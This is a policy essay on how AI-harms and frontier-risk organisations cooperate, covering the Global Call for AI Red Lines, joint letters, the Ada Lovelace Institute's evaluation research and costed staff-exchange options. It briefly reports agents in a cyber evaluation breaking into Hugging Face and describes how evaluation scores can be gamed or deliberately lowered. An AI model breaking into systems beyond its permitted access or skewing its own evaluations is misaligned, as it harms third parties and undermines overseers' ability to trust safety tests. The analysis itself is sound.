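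The AI agent incidents of summer 2026 could also have prompted a joint response. In July, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which tests frontier models, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part. The incidents were relevant to CLTR's interest in incident response and the Ada Lovelace Institute's interest in independent testing, but harms-focused and frontier-risk organisations seem neither to have issued a joint statement nor to have argued with each other in public.

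### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The largest joint campaign is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society and Segerie led it, and Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley helped organise it. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. The risks they listed range from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment and systematic human rights violations.

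More than 90 organisations had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines by July 2026. Connected by Data, ALLAI and the British think tank Demos are on the same list as the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and PauseAI, which work on extreme risks. The Ada Lovelace Institute, AlgorithmWatch, CLTR and SaferAI are not on it. But SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, and its managing director, Henry Papadatos, signed as individuals, according to the call's *Individual Signatories*. Huw Price, a philosopher with links to both CSER and the Ada Lovelace Institute, also signed as an individual.

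Digital rights groups had called for red lines years earlier. ASGI's *Civil society calls for AI red lines* describes how EDRi and 61 other organisations demanded them from the Commission before it proposed the AI Act. They wanted to ban uses of AI that threaten fundamental rights. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a group that defends freedom of expression, later examined what might influence a decision to call for such limits. Neither EDRi nor ARTICLE 19 has signed the global call as an organisation.

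The organisers gave examples of possible red lines, including mass surveillance and the manipulation of children as well as AI control of nuclear weapons and the uncontrolled release of hacking agents. They did not ask signatories to endorse any of them, which made it easy for people with different fears to sign. It also postponed the argument over which lines governments should draw first, and an organisation that had campaigned for particular bans since before the AI Act might have seen little point in a call that proposed none.

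| Occasion | Harms-focused or rights groups | Frontier-risk groups | Signed or took part, of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Fringe, 2023 | Connected by Data and others | No non-profit among the partners | Ada Lovelace Institute |
| Letter on the code of practice, March 2025 | 5Rights, ARTICLE 19 and others | The Future Society, Pour Demain | Ada Lovelace Institute |
| Letter against reopening the AI Act, July 2025 | EDRi, Amnesty International and others | The Future Society | AlgorithmWatch |
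| Letter against the Omnibus, April 2026 | EDRi, Amnesty International and others | None | AlgorithmWatch |
| Call for red lines, from September 2025 | Connected by Data, ALLAI and others | Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, PauseAI and others | None, though two SaferAI leaders signed as individuals |

Child safety comes up more than once. 5Rights signed both 2025 letters, and its founder, Beeban Kidron, signed the call for red lines. People who disagree about the future of AI can still object to AI-generated child abuse images.

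Dunlop also signed the call for red lines, but as director of policy at Lucid Computing, a technology company. He had left the Ada Lovelace Institute by then, so his signature is not evidence of the institute's position.

### Ideas that cross without staff

The Ada Lovelace Institute studied how foundation models are evaluated, a subject central to AI safety. Its researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed people from AI developers, testing companies, universities and civil society. They concluded that tests can be useful but cannot show on their own that a product is safe, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. Laboratory tests miss what happens in use, and developers can manipulate the results.

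For example, suppose a model can answer 60 of the 100 questions on a test. If the developer trains it on the answers to 50 of them, it will get those 50 right and about 30 of the rest, for a score of about 80. On a test of dangerous skills, the developer would prefer a low score, and could get one by withholding tools that a real attacker would give the model.

This is a serious problem for the safety frameworks that SaferAI rates, which rely on such tests to determine when a company must add protection. If a company sets the limit at 70 and a weak test gives a score of 40, the company doesn't add the protection. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended tests for particular settings such as healthcare, more research on testing methods, and support for independent testers. It also wanted regulators to have the power to block a release that appears unsafe. A frontier-risk organisation could use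 all of this without hiring anyone from the institute.

The institute's staff did the research without first working for a frontier-risk organisation. Andrew Strait, who presented the findings, later went to AISI.

While working at the Ada Lovelace Institute, Matt Davies has taken up an idea from AI safety, "gradual disempowerment", as the subject of his doctorate at the London School of Economics. His profile there defines this as the fear that widespread use of AI could weaken the link between human interests and large systems such as markets and democratic institutions, and so undermine people's agency. For example, a government that depends on workers for its taxes has a reason to keep them content. If AI did most of the work, that reason would weaken, even if no AI system ever escaped human control.

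AI safety researchers, including Jan Kulveit and colleagues in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), popularised the term. Davies approaches it through political philosophy and critical theory, and lists Marxism among his research interests. His earlier jobs were outside AI safety, so he didn't need to work in that field to become interested in the problem. Evidently someone can work at the institute and take a large-scale risk seriously, though one doctorate doesn't make this the institute's position.

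### Agreement without a shared theory

Charlotte Stix, whose career has included both the EU's ethics guidelines and Apollo Research, and the legal scholar Matthijs Maas defended this kind of cooperation in *Bridging the gap* (2021). They borrowed Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. Two neighbours might both want a lower speed limit, one for the children's safety and the other for a quieter street, and neither has to persuade the other. Stix and Maas thought that researchers with short-term and long-term concerns could likewise cooperate on selected policies and keep their separate views.

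In the letter on the code of practice, for example, The Future Society and Pour Demain asked the drafters to restore discrimination as a risk, which didn't require ranking it above loss of control.

One reply is that such agreements last only until somebody has to set priorities. A regulator with enough staff to examine only five risks properly will want to know which five, and a coalition that has avoided the question will split over the answer. The Omnibus suggests another weakness, which is that agreement on a text helps only when the text matters to both sides. Most of the work each side does matters mainly to that side.

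Some advocates of a broad coalition think Stix and Maas are too modest. They argue that both kinds of harm come from a few powerful, unaccountable AI companies, so the two sides should fight those companies together. The argument has some appeal, and the signatories of both 2025 letters complained about weak rules for companies. But it doesn't fit every case, since the Dutch government was responsible for its own discriminatory search for benefit fraud. Some frontier-risk organisations also prefer to work with companies. In March 2026, Segerie helped to organise a workshop where Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others compared their risk thresholds, which might have been harder if he were leading a campaign against them.

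### What more exchange could add

Exchanging staff would help most with methods. The organisations only need to agree to sign a joint letter, but to study how AI manipulates people they need someone who can interview users and someone who can estimate what happens when a model has millions of users. People can learn a little of this from publications, but it is harder to learn that way how to notice when a frightened interviewee is leaving something out or when an expert's estimate is a guess.

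More exchange of staff might also reduce misunderstandings. Each side means something different by "safety", and a colleague who has worked on the other side can point this out before it causes problems in a joint draft. Dunlop's experience suggests that meetings can bring some of the same benefits. He told the European AI & Society Fund that the social justice and digital rights groups in its network had taught him to focus on people and their choices instead of treating the technology's effects as inevitable. But those groups were already on the harms-focused side, where he would have met them anyway.

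A third benefit would be less dependence on a few brokers. If one person maintains all the contact between two organisations and has a 25% chance of leaving each year, the link has a 42% chance of lasting three years. With three such people, leaving independently, the chance that at least one remains is 81%. When Dunlop left the Ada Lovelace Institute, some of his contacts in Brussels presumably became less useful to his former colleagues. Links between organisations could weaken in the same way if The Future Society changed its priorities or lost its funding.

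### The case for staying apart

Critics can find more problems when they work separately. Suppose two organisations review a draft law and each has a 40% chance of missing a serious flaw. If they work independently, both will miss it only 16% of the time. If years of staff exchange have taught them to look in the same places, that figure could rise towards 40%. Harms-focused organisations noticed what the code's third draft had lost partly because they cared about different risks from those in its main list. But this benefit depends on the two sides reading each other's work and on officials listening to both.

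Money is another danger, since the two sides mostly have different funders. If a frontier-risk donor paid for a seventh person on the Ada Lovelace Institute's emerging technology team and chose what that person worked on, the donor would control a seventh of the team's time. The team might also start choosing projects that could attract funding for an eighth person. The host could reduce the risk by choosing the subject itself and publishing the terms of the grant.

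Staff might also become less willing to criticise an organisation they hoped to work for, or one where a friend was on secondment. AlgorithmWatch's public criticism would lose much of its value if the organisation had to avoid offending partners. This concern is reasonable, but it applies at least as strongly to recruits from government and industry, whom all these organisations hire without apparent concern.

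When the two sides don't talk to each other, it is also easier for companies to use complaints from AI ethics for purposes that many people in AI ethics would reject. In the AI Fringe report, for example, industry contributors took up the complaint about AI's present effects to promote adoption. They wanted the government to encourage people to adopt AI by prioritising those effects while also preparing for existential risks.

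### Secondments, fellowships and shared projects

The three main options differ in cost. The estimates below use the advertised starting salaries of a policy researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute and an AI policy manager at CLTR. They leave out pensions, taxes and supervisors' time.

| Option | Salary cost | What it would change | Closest thing tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month secondment of an Ada Lovelace Institute researcher to CLTR | About £21,000 | One person learns the other side's methods and brings them home | The Ada Lovelace Institute was open to a secondment for one of its own posts |
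| One-year joint fellowship, with six months at each | About £42,000 | A newcomer gains colleagues and a reputation on both sides | Elliot Jones's summer at GovAI, though only one side ran it |
| Shared project, with one person from each working on it one day a week for six months | About £11,000 | Both teams learn a little and produce something together | The Brussels workshop of SaferAI and the Ada Lovelace Institute |

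There seems to be no record of a secondment between the two kinds of organisation, or of a fellowship they ran jointly. So there are no results to compare, and any expectation about what exchanging staff would achieve rests on argument.

A secondment suits a mid-career researcher who has a skill the host lacks. The home team bears most of the risk. It loses a colleague for six months, which is a serious loss in a team of six, and it may have to pay for a replacement.

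A joint fellowship would do more to connect the two fields' separate career paths because it would reach people before they had chosen between them. It is also the most expensive option and the easiest for a funder to control. Both hosts have so few vacancies that the fellow might well end up working in a ministry afterwards.

Shared projects are cheap and easy to stop, so it makes sense to start with them. Harmful manipulation would be a good subject, since Segerie's consortium has to model that risk for the EU until 2028. A harms-focused organisation could interview people who have come to rely on an AI companion about how its advice has changed what they buy, believe or do. The modellers could then check whether their model left out any route to harm that users described, and the interviewers would learn which answers would change the risk estimate. The two groups could publish separate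 conclusions where they disagreed.

A secondment would be worth its extra £10,000 if the interviewers still couldn't follow the model after six months, or if the modellers kept misreading the interviews.
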